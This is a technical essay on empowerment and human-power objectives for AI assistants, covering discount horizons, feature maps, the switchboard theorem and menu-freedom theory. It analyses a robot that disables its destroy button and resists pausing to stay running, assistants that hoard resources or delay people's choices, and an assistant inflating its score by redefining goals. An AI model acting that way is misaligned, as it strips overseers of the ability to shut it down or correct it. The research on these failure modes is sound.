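
There is an exception when the person has a lasting goal that the state does not record. For example, a vegetarian's lunch today helps predict their suppers next year, no matter how close the discount factor is to 1, but it does not cause those suppers. Effective empowerment then measures how predictable the person is as well as how much control they have.

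Ordinary empowerment over n actions does not vanish at long horizons, because the last few actions in the sequence still affect the final state.

### Hoarding for oneself and stockpiling for someone else

During the first four steps of Stockpile, an observer can't tell whether the assistant is acting for itself or for the person, because in both cases the pantry is locked and the assistant is buying supplies. At step 5, an assistant that scores the person's options has to unlock the pantry, because supplies the person can't use add nothing to the score. If it scores its own options instead, it has a reason to keep the pantry locked, because it loses whatever the person eats.

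Even when the assistant scores the person's options, the pantry may never open. Suppose the assistant finds another investment at step 5 that would keep the pantry locked for four more steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, everything after those four steps still has 96 per cent of its weight, so waiting is worthwhile if the number of outcomes will rise from 64 to 76. At a factor of 0.9, the number would have to rise to about 570. If such investments keep appearing, a very patient assistant has a reason to wait each time, and the person never gets to choose anything.

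The logarithm slows this down, because each delay has to add about 4 per cent to the number of bits to be worthwhile. Eighteen more delays in a row would be justified only if the pantry offered more than 5,000 outcomes at the end. But by then the person would have gone another 72 steps without a choice.

A long horizon can also lead the assistant to oppose irreversible choices that the person wants to make. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on holiday. They do not want an assistant to obstruct such a decision. If the assistant counts holiday destinations but not what the child means to the parents, a longer horizon makes the loss look larger because it includes more years of missed holidays.

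An assistant may also gain power without seeking it. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that does research and tells a person what it finds. If only the robot can understand some of the findings, its power may grow more than the person's. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem as long as the person gains too. A score that counts only the person's options is unaffected by the widening gap, unless the assistant predicts that the gap will later reduce those options.

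### The pause button and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham also analyse whether a robot with their objective would let a person switch it off. In their model, the person can attain various goals and has x bits of power when the robot is not running and y bits, which is more, when it is. The robot can enable or disable two buttons. One pauses it until the person presses again, and the other destroys it. The person's possible goals include having the robot paused or running, and having it destroyed or intact, so a working button itself gives the person power. The robot expects the person to pause it with probability p, and to destroy it with probability q, whenever they can.

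They find that for most values of these quantities, the robot disables the destroy button. It enables the pause button unless p, q or y − x is too large. The person loses the robot's help only for a while if it is paused, but permanently if it is destroyed.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect of the horizon. It replaces Heitzig and Potham's full objective with a plain discounted average of bits. The person has 4 bits with the robot's help and 1 bit without it, and a working button adds 1 bit.

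With a pause button, the person has 5 bits while the robot runs and 2 while it is paused, since they can still restart it. On average, this is better than the 4 bits they have without a button if the robot is paused for less than a third of the discounted time. Changing the discount factor makes no difference if that share stays the same.

A person with a destroy button has 5 bits until they press it and 1 bit forever after. If the robot expects a 1 per cent chance of a press at each step, the average is 4.67 bits at a discount factor of 0.9, so the robot leaves the button working. At 0.99 the average is 3.01 bits, so it disables the button. The robot switches at a discount factor of about 0.971, or an effective horizon of 34 steps. Heitzig and Potham's own objective gives extra weight to periods in which people have little power, which strengthens the case for disabling the button.

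The robot in this example keeps itself running because it calculates that the person would be worse off without it, not for its own sake. The person may want to destroy it because that calculation is wrong, for example if the robot overestimates how much it helps. Overestimating its help would also make the robot more reluctant to allow a pause, and so would the person's real dependence on it, because both increase the estimated y − x. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might sometimes refuse to be paused or destroyed, but they are not sure that this is undesirable, since it happens only when refusing increases human power as their objective measures it. In practice, the robot has to estimate that increase with its own model of the world.

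One proposed way to reduce people's dependence on the robot is to make it assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even reducing human power. A robot that planned for this would have a reason to help people manage without it. It would also have some reason to leave the destroy button working, because the person might one day need to press it.

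## Why does the choice of features change which options the assistant protects?

At a long horizon, the kitchen assistant chooses Stockpile because the person will later have 64 outcomes to choose from. That number depends on which outcomes the designer treats as different. If many of the 64 differ only in the brand of tinned tomatoes, a designer who ignores brands gets a much smaller count, and the assistant may choose another plan even though nothing in the kitchen has changed.

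### Feature maps

A *feature map* is a function φ that gives every state a label. States with the same label form a group, and the objective treats the group as a single outcome. Empowerment then becomes

Eₙ(s; φ) = max I(A; φ(Sₙ))

One feature map is coarser than another if its labels can be worked out from the other's. "Supper or no supper" is coarser than "which supper". Making the features coarser can never raise empowerment. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, which says that processing a message cannot add information about where it came from. For any way of choosing the actions,

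I(A; S) = I(A; φ(S)) + I(A; S | φ(S))

The left side of the formula is the information the full state contains about the person's actions. The right side is the information the label contains about them, plus whatever the full state adds once the label is known. That last term is never negative, so the label contains at most as much information about the actions as the state does. In a deterministic world, this follows from counting, because 64 outcomes can't be sorted into more than 64 groups.

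*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) applies the same inequality to recorded data and finds that coarser labels never carry more information than finer ones, whatever the data set. A designer therefore can't choose features by picking the highest score, because the finest description always scores at least as high as any coarser one.

The inequality limits each plan's score separately, so it doesn't guarantee that the plans keep the same ranking when the features become coarser. Suppose one plan lets the person put each of four spice jars on either of two shelves, which gives 16 arrangements but only one possible supper. Another plan lets them choose among 8 suppers. If the features record every difference, the jar plan scores 4 bits and the supper plan scores 3. If they record only the supper, the jar plan scores 0 bits and the supper plan still scores 3. A plan whose n outcomes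 fall into k equal groups loses log₂(n/k) bits, so the ranking can reverse when one plan's outcomes fall into larger groups than another's. When neither map is coarser than the other, as with "how much money is left" and "which supper", the inequality doesn't determine which map gives the higher score.

### The same world with a different record

Variations on the pushable-box experiment isolate the effect of features. Salge and colleagues report that if the agent can still push the box but no longer sense its position, the cells near the box lose their advantage and every cell scores the same, even though the agent can bring about the same states of the world as before. When the box can't move, nearby cells score lower because it is in the way, whether or not the agent senses it.

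Recording the position of a box that nobody can move is harmless. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, prove more generally that, under their assumptions, agents that learn by maximising empowerment can ignore features that have nothing to do with control, such as the colour of a maze's walls. A designer doesn't need to remove the weather from the assistant's description of the world. The problem is details that a person can control but does not care about.

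Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, changed the features in a much larger simulation, in which a four-legged robot shares an arena with a ball. When they counted results using all 42 quantities that describe the scene, including the robot's joint angles, the robot learned to walk to the middle of the arena and stay there, since it has the most room to move away from the walls. When they used only the ball's position, the robot went to the ball, which it could then kick in different directions. The robot could perceive the whole scene in both cases, because the restriction applied only to which results counted.

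### Features that are too fine

Ji, Lin and colleagues restricted the features because an agent can otherwise achieve high empowerment by disturbing "controllable but meaningless variables". When one version of their method counted all 42 quantities, the robot learned tiny movements that the algorithm could tell apart, and its estimated empowerment was high although it did nothing of interest. The researchers therefore also judged their agents by outside measures, such as the distance to the ball.

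In a world that varies smoothly and has no noise, the number of possible outcomes is unlimited, because every slightly different joint angle counts as a new one. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that a state can have unlimited empowerment and still give an agent almost no ability to adapt to a new reward, if that reward also varies smoothly. Such a reward hardly differs between two positions that are very close together, so being able to choose between them barely helps the agent.

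An assistant whose features distinguish every shade of white would spend its effort in the wrong place. Suppose it has time either to repair an oven that makes 8 dishes possible or to install a lamp with 1,000 shades of white. The lamp is worth about 10 bits (log2 of 1,000) and the oven 3 (log2 of 8), so the assistant installs the lamp, and the person can't cook any of the 8 dishes.

Very fine features can also make the score useless for comparing states. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions then counts as a different outcome, so every state gets the same score. States also get the same score in a small maze when outcomes are counted over a very long horizon.

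A designer may also change the score by accident by making the assistant's model of the world more detailed. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) argues against treating each single state as a goal, partly because that set of goals would behave badly whenever someone refined the model.

### Features that are too coarse

If the features record only whether there is supper, an assistant can replace a varied pantry with a hundred kilos of rice without lowering its score, even though the person can now make only one kind of supper instead of eight. Any recorded gain, however small, would then be enough to make the swap score higher than keeping the pantry.

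An agent can still protect something its features leave out if the recorded features depend on it. Ji, Lin and colleagues also trained agents in Crafter, a survival game like Minecraft, and recorded only the contents of the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because they did not want the agent to seek fine control over them, for example by learning to lower its own health. The agents still learned to dodge and kill zombies, because a dead agent has no control over its inventory. Likewise, an assistant that records only meals would have a reason to keep the person healthy enough to cook, but not to keep their family photographs.

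Coarse labels cause another problem if the assistant uses them to predict what will happen. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which grouping two states makes the next step depend on earlier actions that the label does not record. No model built on the labels alone can then reproduce the original world. The same would happen in the kitchen if "oven works" and "oven works but the gas runs out tonight" had the same label.

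Labels that work for counting outcomes may therefore be too coarse for describing the present. Bastankhah and colleagues give the example of a door that is locked or open with equal probability. The two states can share a label as outcomes, since no action makes one more likely than the other. But they are very different starting points, because the open door leads to more options.

An assistant may not be able to discover by itself that its features treat two different states as the same. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* constructs a case in which an agent gives two different states the same label and so acts the same way in both. Whatever it does, it lands in each of them half the time. The labels it observes fit its faulty model perfectly, so no number of further labels would expose the error; only a record of the underlying states would.

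### The switchboard theorem

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that fine features can make an assistant prefer a plan that leaves the person unable to reach any of their goals. Their example has a hub with N rooms leading off it and a board of m switches. The person wants to reach one room, and the assistant does not know which. At each step the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch, or wait. Nobody can leave a room after entering it.

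The assistant chooses between a policy under which the switches work and the doors are locked, and one under which the doors work and the switches are stuck. Everything is deterministic, and the features record the person's location and the setting of every switch. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories over T steps, so the calculation is as follows.

With working switches, the person can do m + 1 distinguishable things at each step: flip any one of the m switches or leave the board alone. Each sequence gives a different history, so there are (m + 1)ᵀ histories and empowerment is

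T log₂(m + 1)

With working doors, the person can enter any of the N rooms at any of the T steps, or stay in the hub throughout. That makes NT + 1 histories, and empowerment is

log₂(NT + 1)

With 4 rooms, 7 switches and 3 steps, there are 8³ = 512 possible histories if the switches work and 13 if the doors work. Empowerment is therefore higher with working switches, at 9 bits compared with 3.70 for working doors. But the person can't reach any of the rooms with working switches, while working doors would let them reliably reach whichever room they want. Individual power, which counts attainable goals instead of states, is higher with working doors.

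The theorem holds for any number of goals. If there are at least N + 1 switches, the switches score higher on empowerment at every horizon, and the gap grows without limit as the horizon or the number of switches increases. In the table, there are always 4 rooms and 7 switches, and only the counting horizon changes.

| Steps | Switches work (bits) | Doors work (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.32 |
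| 3 | 9 | 3.70 |
| 10 | 30 | 5.36 |
| 100 | 300 | 8.65 |

Each extra step adds 3 bits to the score for the switches, but for the doors it only adds another moment at which the person could enter a room. A longer horizon therefore magnifies the effect of a poor choice of features, and it can even cause the switches to outscore the doors in the first place. With a single switch, the doors score higher up to 4 steps, but the switch scores higher from 5 steps on. At 5 steps, the switch has 32 possible histories and the doors have 21.

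The gap grows more slowly if we count only final states, as the original definition of empowerment does, instead of whole histories. After 3 steps, the board could be in 64 settings and the person in 5 places, or 6 bits against 2.32. From 7 steps on, all 128 settings are reachable, so the switches' score stays at 7 bits. The ranking is still wrong, but lengthening the horizon further does not make it worse.

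Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that if the person used the switches to signal which room they want, this could convey at most 2 bits, since there are only four rooms. The other 7 bits would still have no bearing on any goal. In any case, this assistant is not listening for signals, and the doors stay locked.

The example is artificial, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that real environments share its main property, which is that people's goals are few and coarse compared with the number of states a rich environment can be in. Someone who wants a clean room does not care where each speck of dust lies. In the example, a feature map that recorded only the person's location would solve the problem, because empowerment with working switches would drop to zero. But to choose that map, the designer has to know that the person's goals concern rooms and not switches.

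*The Geometry of Empowerment* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In a world with finitely many states, a state's empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown reward if the reward comes from a distribution that favours no direction over any other. If the distribution is uneven, a state with high empowerment may give no ability to adapt. Counting every state as an outcome is thus reasonable when the person might care about any difference as much as any other, which is not true in the switchboard example.

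### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested how far the measures diverge in environments that were not designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person had eight actions, each with its own randomly drawn chances of leading to five outcomes. Any outcome could be the person's goal, and the person took one action, always the one most likely to achieve that goal.

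The researchers compared three scores: empowerment; *goal revelation*, the number of bits an observer would learn about the person's goal by watching what happens; and a guaranteed minimum for goal revelation, calculated from individual power. In this simulation, that minimum ranks the states in the same order as individual power does.

The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments. The same state scored highest on both goal revelation and its guaranteed minimum in 41.8 per cent. Two unrelated scores would share a top state out of fifty only 2 per cent of the time, so the measures are clearly related. When the top states differed, the best state on one measure usually ranked near the top on the other. The state with the highest guaranteed minimum was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

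For an assistant's designer, the most relevant comparison is between empowerment and the score based on individual power. The paper reports no best-state figure for this pair, but it gives a rank correlation of 0.58 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation), the weakest of the three. The agreement between empowerment and goal revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three goals and four actions to 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions.

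Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that the simulation favours agreement between the measures. Every outcome in it is a possible goal, so it has nothing like the switchboard, which the person can control but has no use for. Adding such details could reduce the agreement to zero. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to a real kitchen, where most of what a person can change doesn't interest them. They do show that the measures can disagree even when the features are as good as they could be.

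### The three plans with other features

The original counts for the kitchen plans treated every recorded difference as an option. If the designer counts only differences that the person could care about, Serve offers 4 outcomes at each of the first four steps and 8 afterwards. Spend down offers 8 and then 1, and Stockpile offers 1 and then 4. Most of Stockpile's original 64 outcomes are the same four suppers made with different tins.

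With w for γ⁴, as before, the scores in bits are 2 + w for Serve, 3 − 3w for Spend down and 2w for Stockpile. Stockpile scores below Serve at any discount factor, because 2w is always less than 2 + w. Serve beats Spend down when w is above 1/4, which again requires a discount factor above 0.707. The threshold is unchanged because both plans lost the same number of bits in each period, so Spend down is still 1 bit ahead at first and 3 bits behind later.

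If the features record only money, Serve gives the person 1 bit throughout, Spend down gives 1 bit and then 0, and Stockpile gives 0 and then 6. The scores are 1, 1 − w and 6w. Spend down never scores higher than Serve, and Stockpile beats Serve when w is above 1/6, which corresponds to a discount factor above about 0.64.

| Features | Serve (bits, before and from step 5) | Spend down | Stockpile | What the assistant picks as the discount factor rises |
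|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded differences | 3, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 6 | Spend down, then Serve from 0.707, then Stockpile from 0.880 |
| Differences the person could care about | 2, 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | Spend down, then Serve from 0.707 |
| Money only | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 6 | Serve, then Stockpile from about 0.64 |

The money-only assistant starts stockpiling at an effective horizon of 2.8 steps, compared with 8.3 under the original features. At a discount factor of 0.8, it chooses Stockpile, which gives the person an average of 0.82 bits of choice they could care about, when Serve would have given them 2.41. Shortening the horizon would prevent this, but the fault is in the features.

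Better features also make the horizon easier to set. Under the original features, no single discount factor led the assistant to pick Serve both in the ordinary kitchen and in the slower one, where the early phase lasts forty steps. When the features include only differences the person could care about, any discount factor above 0.966 works in both.

This result depends partly on the numbers chosen. If Stockpile really led to 16 outcomes that the person could care about, it would score 4w and win at factors above about 0.90. Good features remove the false benefits of stockpiling, but where the benefits are real, the designer still has to decide how long the person should wait for them.

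### Ranking menus by size

Economists met the same problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer, and proposed three axioms:

- Any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom, namely none.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than one with only one of them.
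- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which offers more freedom.

Each assumption seems reasonable, but together they imply that a menu with more options always offers more freedom. Soup alone ties with pie alone, so adding bread to both shows that soup and bread tie with pie and bread. Bread alone ties with roast alone, so adding pie to both shows that pie and bread tie with pie and roast. The same reasoning shows that all two-option menus tie. Since two options beat one, adding another option to both sides shows that three beat two, and so on. Pattanaik and Xu called the result a "naive principle" and did not recommend it. Empowerment in a deterministic world ranks menus the same way, because the logarithm rises with the number of outcomes.

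The usual counterexample concerns near-identical options. Suppose one commuter can only take a blue car and another can only take the train. By the first axiom, they are equally free. If each can then also take a red car, they are still equally free by the third axiom, although the first can choose only between two colours of car and the second can choose between a car and a train. Worthless options cause a similar problem, since a menu of three spoiled dishes counts as offering more freedom than a menu of two good ones. Amartya Sen argued that it is absurd to measure people's freedom without regard to what they prefer.

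One remedy in this literature is to group similar options and count the groups, which amounts to using a feature map. But similarity comes in degrees. In a long row of soups, each with one more grain of salt than the one before, neighbouring soups taste the same, yet the first is bland and the last is inedible. Wherever the designer divides the row into groups, two soups that taste the same will count as different options.

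Another remedy is to measure how far apart the options are. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, examined several ways of doing this without using people's preferences, and found that each led to an impossibility result, in which the conditions he wanted the ranking to meet could not all hold. He also found that much depends on how one measures the distances. The same is true of the variance of final states, which Du and colleagues used in place of empowerment in the game Lunar Lander. Recording a position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000, so if the other features keep their units, that position may dominate the score.

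## How can an objective count only the options people could care about?

The rankings of menus described so far take no account of what people might want from them. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) models a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later, without yet knowing what they will want. Such a person never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it. They may also prefer two menus combined to either one alone. If they knew their future tastes, they would have no reason to, because the menu with their favourite item would be just as good as the combined one.

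We can score a menu M for this person by taking the best item it offers under each taste they might have, and averaging over the tastes:

V(M) = Σ p(t) × max Uₜ(x)

The sum runs over tastes t, p(t) is the probability of each taste, Uₜ(x) is the value of item x under that taste, and the maximum runs over the items in M. Kreps proved that if a person's ranking of menus meets two conditions, it looks as if the person had scored the menus in essentially this way. *Closure operators* (2022) calls the conditions desire for flexibility (a larger menu is never worse) and ordinal submodularity (if an item adds nothing to a menu, it adds nothing to a larger menu either).

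Suppose tomorrow will be cold with probability 0.7 and hot with probability 0.3, and a person values three suppers as follows.

| Supper | Value on a cold day | Value on a hot day |
|---|---|---|
| Stew | 10 | 1 |
| Soup | 9 | 2 |
| Salad | 2 | 10 |

A menu with only stew is worth 7.3. Adding soup raises its value only to 7.6, while adding salad raises it to 10. Adding soup to a menu that already has stew and salad doesn't raise its value at all. A count of outcomes would rank the two pairs equally and put all three dishes above either pair.

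Counting is a special case of Kreps's formula. Suppose there are N possible outcomes and the person wants exactly one of them, with each equally likely. A menu's value is then the number of outcomes on it divided by N. An assistant that counts outcomes therefore behaves as if each outcome it records as distinct were equally likely to be the only one the person wants. POWER averages over possible goals, with reward functions in place of tastes, but its designer still has to choose which reward functions to include. Kreps's theorem doesn't help with that choice, because it derives possible tastes from a complete ranking of menus, which an assistant doesn't have.

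### Individual power, step by step

Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power averages over goals in a world where goals take time to attain and attempts can fail. The designer supplies a family of goals, each defined as the set of states in which it counts as attained. "Bread for supper" is the set of all states with bread on the table, whatever brand of tomatoes is in the cupboard. Differences between states that don't affect whether any goal in the family is attained add nothing to the score.

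For each goal g, the assistant then computes C(s, g), which is how capable the person is of attaining g from state s:

- If s is one of the states in g, C(s, g) = 1.
- If s is a final state outside g, C(s, g) = 0.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γₕ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′.

Here γₕ is the discount factor for how long the person takes. The result is a discounted probability of attaining the goal. The assistant calculates the average using a model of how the person would act if they had that goal. Its own policy stays the same for every goal, because the assistant doesn't know which one the person has.

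Suppose the person wants bread but has no flour. A flour order will arrive tomorrow with probability 0.9 or not at all, baking takes another day, and γₕ is 0.95. C is 1 once the person has bread. When they have flour, bread is one day away, so C is 0.95. Today, C is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.81. If the person can't bake, C is zero even if they have plenty of flour.

The last step combines the goals:

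I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is a number above 1. If ζ = 2 and the person could also have an omelette tomorrow, with C = 0.95, but could attain no other goal, the sum would be 0.66 + 0.90. Individual power would then be 0.64 bits, compared with 1 bit for two goals that were certain and immediate.

The exponent also shortens the counting horizon. A goal that takes k days contributes γₕ to the power ζk, so at ζ = 2 a factor of 0.95 acts like 0.9025, and the effective horizon falls from 20 days to about 10. A designer who raised ζ to make the assistant give more weight to reliability would also make it give less weight to the bakery next spring.

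### Which axioms force the formula

Heitzig and Potham derive the last step from conditions that they think a measure of power should meet. Four of them establish that the score must be a sum over goals, possibly rescaled:

- *Neutrality*: only the capabilities matter, regardless of which goal has which.
- The score changes smoothly and rises whenever any capability rises.
- *Independence*: a goal that is equally attainable in two states has no effect on which state ranks higher.
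- Adding a goal that the person can't attain changes nothing.

So the score is F(Σ f(C)) for some increasing functions F and f. Two more conditions restrict f. *Delay invariance* requires that multiplying every capability by the same factor never changes the ranking of states, so f must raise C to a fixed exponent. *Reliability preference* requires that power rises when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so the exponent must be greater than 1. Finally, power must add up across unrelated activities, so F must be a logarithm. For example, a person with 4 possible suppers and 8 possible garden layouts has 32 combinations, and in base 2 the logarithm gives 2 bits for supper, 3 bits for the garden and 5 bits for both together.

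The recursion for C is less well justified. Six further axioms narrow it down but do not fully determine it, and Heitzig and Potham say they then chose the simplest form for pragmatic reasons.

Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, uses coin tosses to motivate the reliability condition. One person can choose between two certain outcomes. Another can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, and so can attain any of four goals with probability 1/2. With ζ = 1, both people have 1 bit of power. With ζ = 2, the first still has 1 bit but the second has 0, which fits the intuition that people have less power when their outcomes depend on luck.

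But the same condition also gives the assistant a reason to make easy goals easier at the expense of hard ones. Suppose bread and a roast are each attainable with probability 0.5, and the assistant could change this to 0.1 for bread and 0.9 for the roast. A person who is equally likely to want either gets their wish half the time in both cases, so Kreps's average stays the same. With ζ = 2, however, the change raises individual power by 0.71 bits.

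Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly for symmetry. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes for certain, the formula gives log₂ k bits. If chance picks among the k outcomes whatever the person does, it gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ = 2. This symmetry is weak evidence of how much unreliability people would accept in exchange for more choice.

### What the goal family still decides

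Neutrality gives every goal in the family the same weight, so how the designer divides up the goals determines what matters. If the family contains eight goals for supper and a thousand for shades of white light, the assistant will again install the lamp before it repairs the oven. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variations than others and that some may be much broader.

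Their one requirement for the family is *coverage*, meaning that every state must belong to at least one goal. This ensures that individual power is never negative, since at least one goal is always attained already. It doesn't ensure that the family is sensible, because a family with a single goal that contains every state meets the requirement and gives every situation 0 bits. Coverage also requires including states that nobody would want. "The kitchen is on fire" has to be in some goal, and if it is a goal of its own, the assistant gets credit for making it attainable.

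In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham offer a way to avoid choosing a family, which is to make each state a goal. Individual power then satisfies

2^I(s) = 1 + γₕ^ζ Σ P(s′)^ζ 2^I(s′)

where P(s′) is the probability that the person gets to s′ next if they try to. When several routes lead to the same state, the formula counts each route as a goal. This makes the calculation easier but brings back the switchboard problem. With 4 rooms, 7 switches and 3 steps, and ignoring the discount, the formula gives about 9.2 bits when only the switches work and 4.8 when only the doors do. Letting the state representation supply the goals therefore gives up the advantage of having goals in the first place.

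### How many options to offer

Because the assistant takes account of how well people choose, individual power can fall when there are too many options. Heitzig and Potham consider an assistant that decides how many actions, k, to offer a person, each of which attains a different goal. The person tends to pick the right one but makes mistakes. In the standard *Boltzmann* model of such a person, the probability of picking the right action is

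e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how accurately they choose. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows they approach perfection. Individual power is then

log₂ k + ζ log₂ [e^β / (e^β + k − 1)]

The first term rises with k and the second falls. They balance when e^β + k − 1 = ζk, so the best number of options is

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19.

| Options offered | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
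|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.25 | 3.32 |
| 19 | 0.53 | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 2.21 | 5.32 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.51 | 6.64 |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could. With 19 options and β = 3, the person gets the wrong thing 47 per cent of the time, although Heitzig and Potham conclude that their assistant avoids overwhelming people. At ζ = 2, the best menu leaves the chance of success a little above one half whatever the value of β, because the assistant gives a more accurate chooser more options until about half of the choices fail again. For an accurate chooser to succeed nine times out of ten, ζ would have to be about 10.

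The optimal number of options is also sensitive to the estimate of β, falling to 6 at β = 2 and rising to 147 at β = 5. The model also assumes a single flat list in which every wrong option is equally tempting. If the assistant arranged 16 options as four groups of four, and the person chose with β = 3 at each stage, they would succeed 76 per cent of the time instead of 57, and individual power would rise from 2.39 to 3.20 bits (ignoring the extra step). A sensible assistant would therefore group the options before removing any.

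People sometimes want fewer options for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space*, extend Kreps's analysis to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves, such as someone who keeps biscuits out of the house. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) adds the case of a person who prefers a smaller menu because of how their choice may look in hindsight. Individual power doesn't account for either preference, because for a perfectly accurate chooser it never falls when an option is added.

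Imperfect choice also changes the comparison of the three kitchen plans. The table shows individual power at β = 3 and ζ = 2, before step 5 and from step 5 on, assuming the person immediately gets whatever they pick. The second row also assumes that each supper has the same number of versions, so picking the wrong tin does no harm.

| Goals | Serve | Spend down | Stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every recorded outcome | 2.14, 2.39 | 2.39, 0.86 | 0, 1.90 |
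| Outcomes the person could care about | 1.60, 2.14 | 2.14, 0 | 0, 1.60 |

In both rows Stockpile scores below Serve in both periods, so no discount factor makes the assistant hoard. Serve beats Spend down at factors above about 0.61 in the first row and 0.67 in the second. But in the first row Stockpile scores low for the wrong reason, which is that the person picks the right one of 64 outcomes only 24 per cent of the time. The score doesn't reflect that the 64 outcomes amount to only four different suppers, and it would be just as low if the person might want any of 64 different suppers.

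### Weighting goals by how likely they are

An assistant could weight each goal by the estimated probability that the person has it, instead of weighting all goals equally. Heitzig and Potham suggest this as a middle ground, in which the assistant starts out ignorant of the person's goals and updates its estimates as it watches. The faster it learned, the more it would behave like an ordinary assistant that infers what the person wants, and the fewer options it would keep open.

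Weighting solves the problem of the thousand shades of white, but the assistant can then neglect anything the person rarely wants. If it puts a probability of 0.97 on bread and 0.01 on each of three other suppers, removing the other three lowers the log of the weighted sum by only 0.04 bits. With equal weights, the loss would be 2 bits. The assistant would also place too little value on keeping a fire extinguisher, because people almost never want to use one.

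In Kreps's formula, a high value in an unlikely case can make up for its low probability, but the two are hard to learn separately. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that earlier models of menu choice could not separate a person's tastes from their beliefs about which tastes they would have. Someone who thinks a hot day is unlikely but would be miserable without salad on one ranks menus the same way as someone who thinks a hot day is likely but would mind only a little. Sadowski separates tastes from beliefs by observing how a person's choice of menus changes with the information they receive, which requires more data than a household assistant is likely to have.

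Goals that a person has not yet formed are harder to account for. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) objects that the model of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini makes a strong assumption, that people already have a coherent view of everything they might later value. Ahn and Sarver (2013) study people who lack such a view. They compare the menus people choose with what those people later pick from them, and characterise when someone has completely overlooked a taste that turns up at the moment of choice. For example, a person might place no value on keeping salad on the menu and then often order it. An assistant could learn from such a surprise only if salad was still on the menu. If it gave salad a weight of zero and stopped buying it, it would never get the evidence it needed to raise that weight.

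### Counting what people's behaviour reveals

Effective empowerment avoids a list of goals by measuring only the influence people's actual behaviour has. It leaves out the lamp if nobody ever adjusts it. But it also leaves out every option people don't currently use, including those they stopped trying because they never worked. For example, the behaviour of someone whose oven has been broken for years gives no sign that they would like to bake.

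Goal revelation, the number of bits an observer would learn about a person's goal from what happens, has a different weakness. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that it is the same for a working interface and one that always delivers the wrong thing. Suppose a person is equally likely to want soup or pie and presses the matching button. The working interface delivers the chosen dish with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. The scrambled interface delivers pie when the person presses "soup" and soup when they press "pie", also with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing.

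| Interface | Goal revelation | Chance of getting soup if wanted | Chance of getting pie if wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 bits | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Scrambled | 0.9 bits | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, an observer who knows the wiring can infer the goal whenever a dish arrives. Mutual information depends only on how well the outcomes distinguish the goals, so it doesn't change when the outcomes are swapped. The result holds for any number of goals and any rearrangement that leaves no goal with its own outcome, provided that pursuing one goal never attained another before the rearrangement. Empowerment doesn't change either, because the person's actions still determine the outcome. Individual power does reveal the problem, because every capability falls to zero.

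The theorem assumes that the person keeps pressing the same buttons. Most people would work out a simple swap after getting one unwanted pie, and an assistant whose model allowed for this would give the scrambled interface nearly the maximum score for individual power too. If the wiring changed at random every day, people couldn't learn it, but goal revelation would fall as well. The result therefore matters most for choices that people make once or rarely, such as filling in a form that sends their savings to the wrong account. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a small version of the problem had appeared in earlier work on assistive interfaces, where shuffling the keys left the information from command to result unchanged. That work added a term to the objective that relied on users acting more erratically when an interface made no sense to them.

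### Learning the features from data

A designer could also let the assistant learn which differences matter. Myers and colleagues' assistant uses contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to distinguish states that followed an action from states picked at random. The network keeps whatever information helps with that task. This tends to remove details that people can't influence, but it would keep a robot's joint angles or the setting of a useless switch, because these help a great deal in telling the states apart.

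Heitzig and Potham hope instead to derive goal families from large language models, which contain a lot of information about what people in general want. This would need no data about the particular person, and it would probably rank "bread for supper" above "switch 5 up". However, it would favour goals that people often write about, so someone with an unusual hobby, or a wish nobody has had before, would get little protection, as with likelihood weights.

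### When the assistant can change its own measure

All these methods become less reliable if the assistant can influence the goal family, the features or the model of the person. Suppose it learns its goal family as it goes along, and starts to count each supper as 16 separate goals, one for each brand of tomatoes. Eight attainable goals become 128, and individual power rises from 3 bits to 7, although the person has gained nothing.

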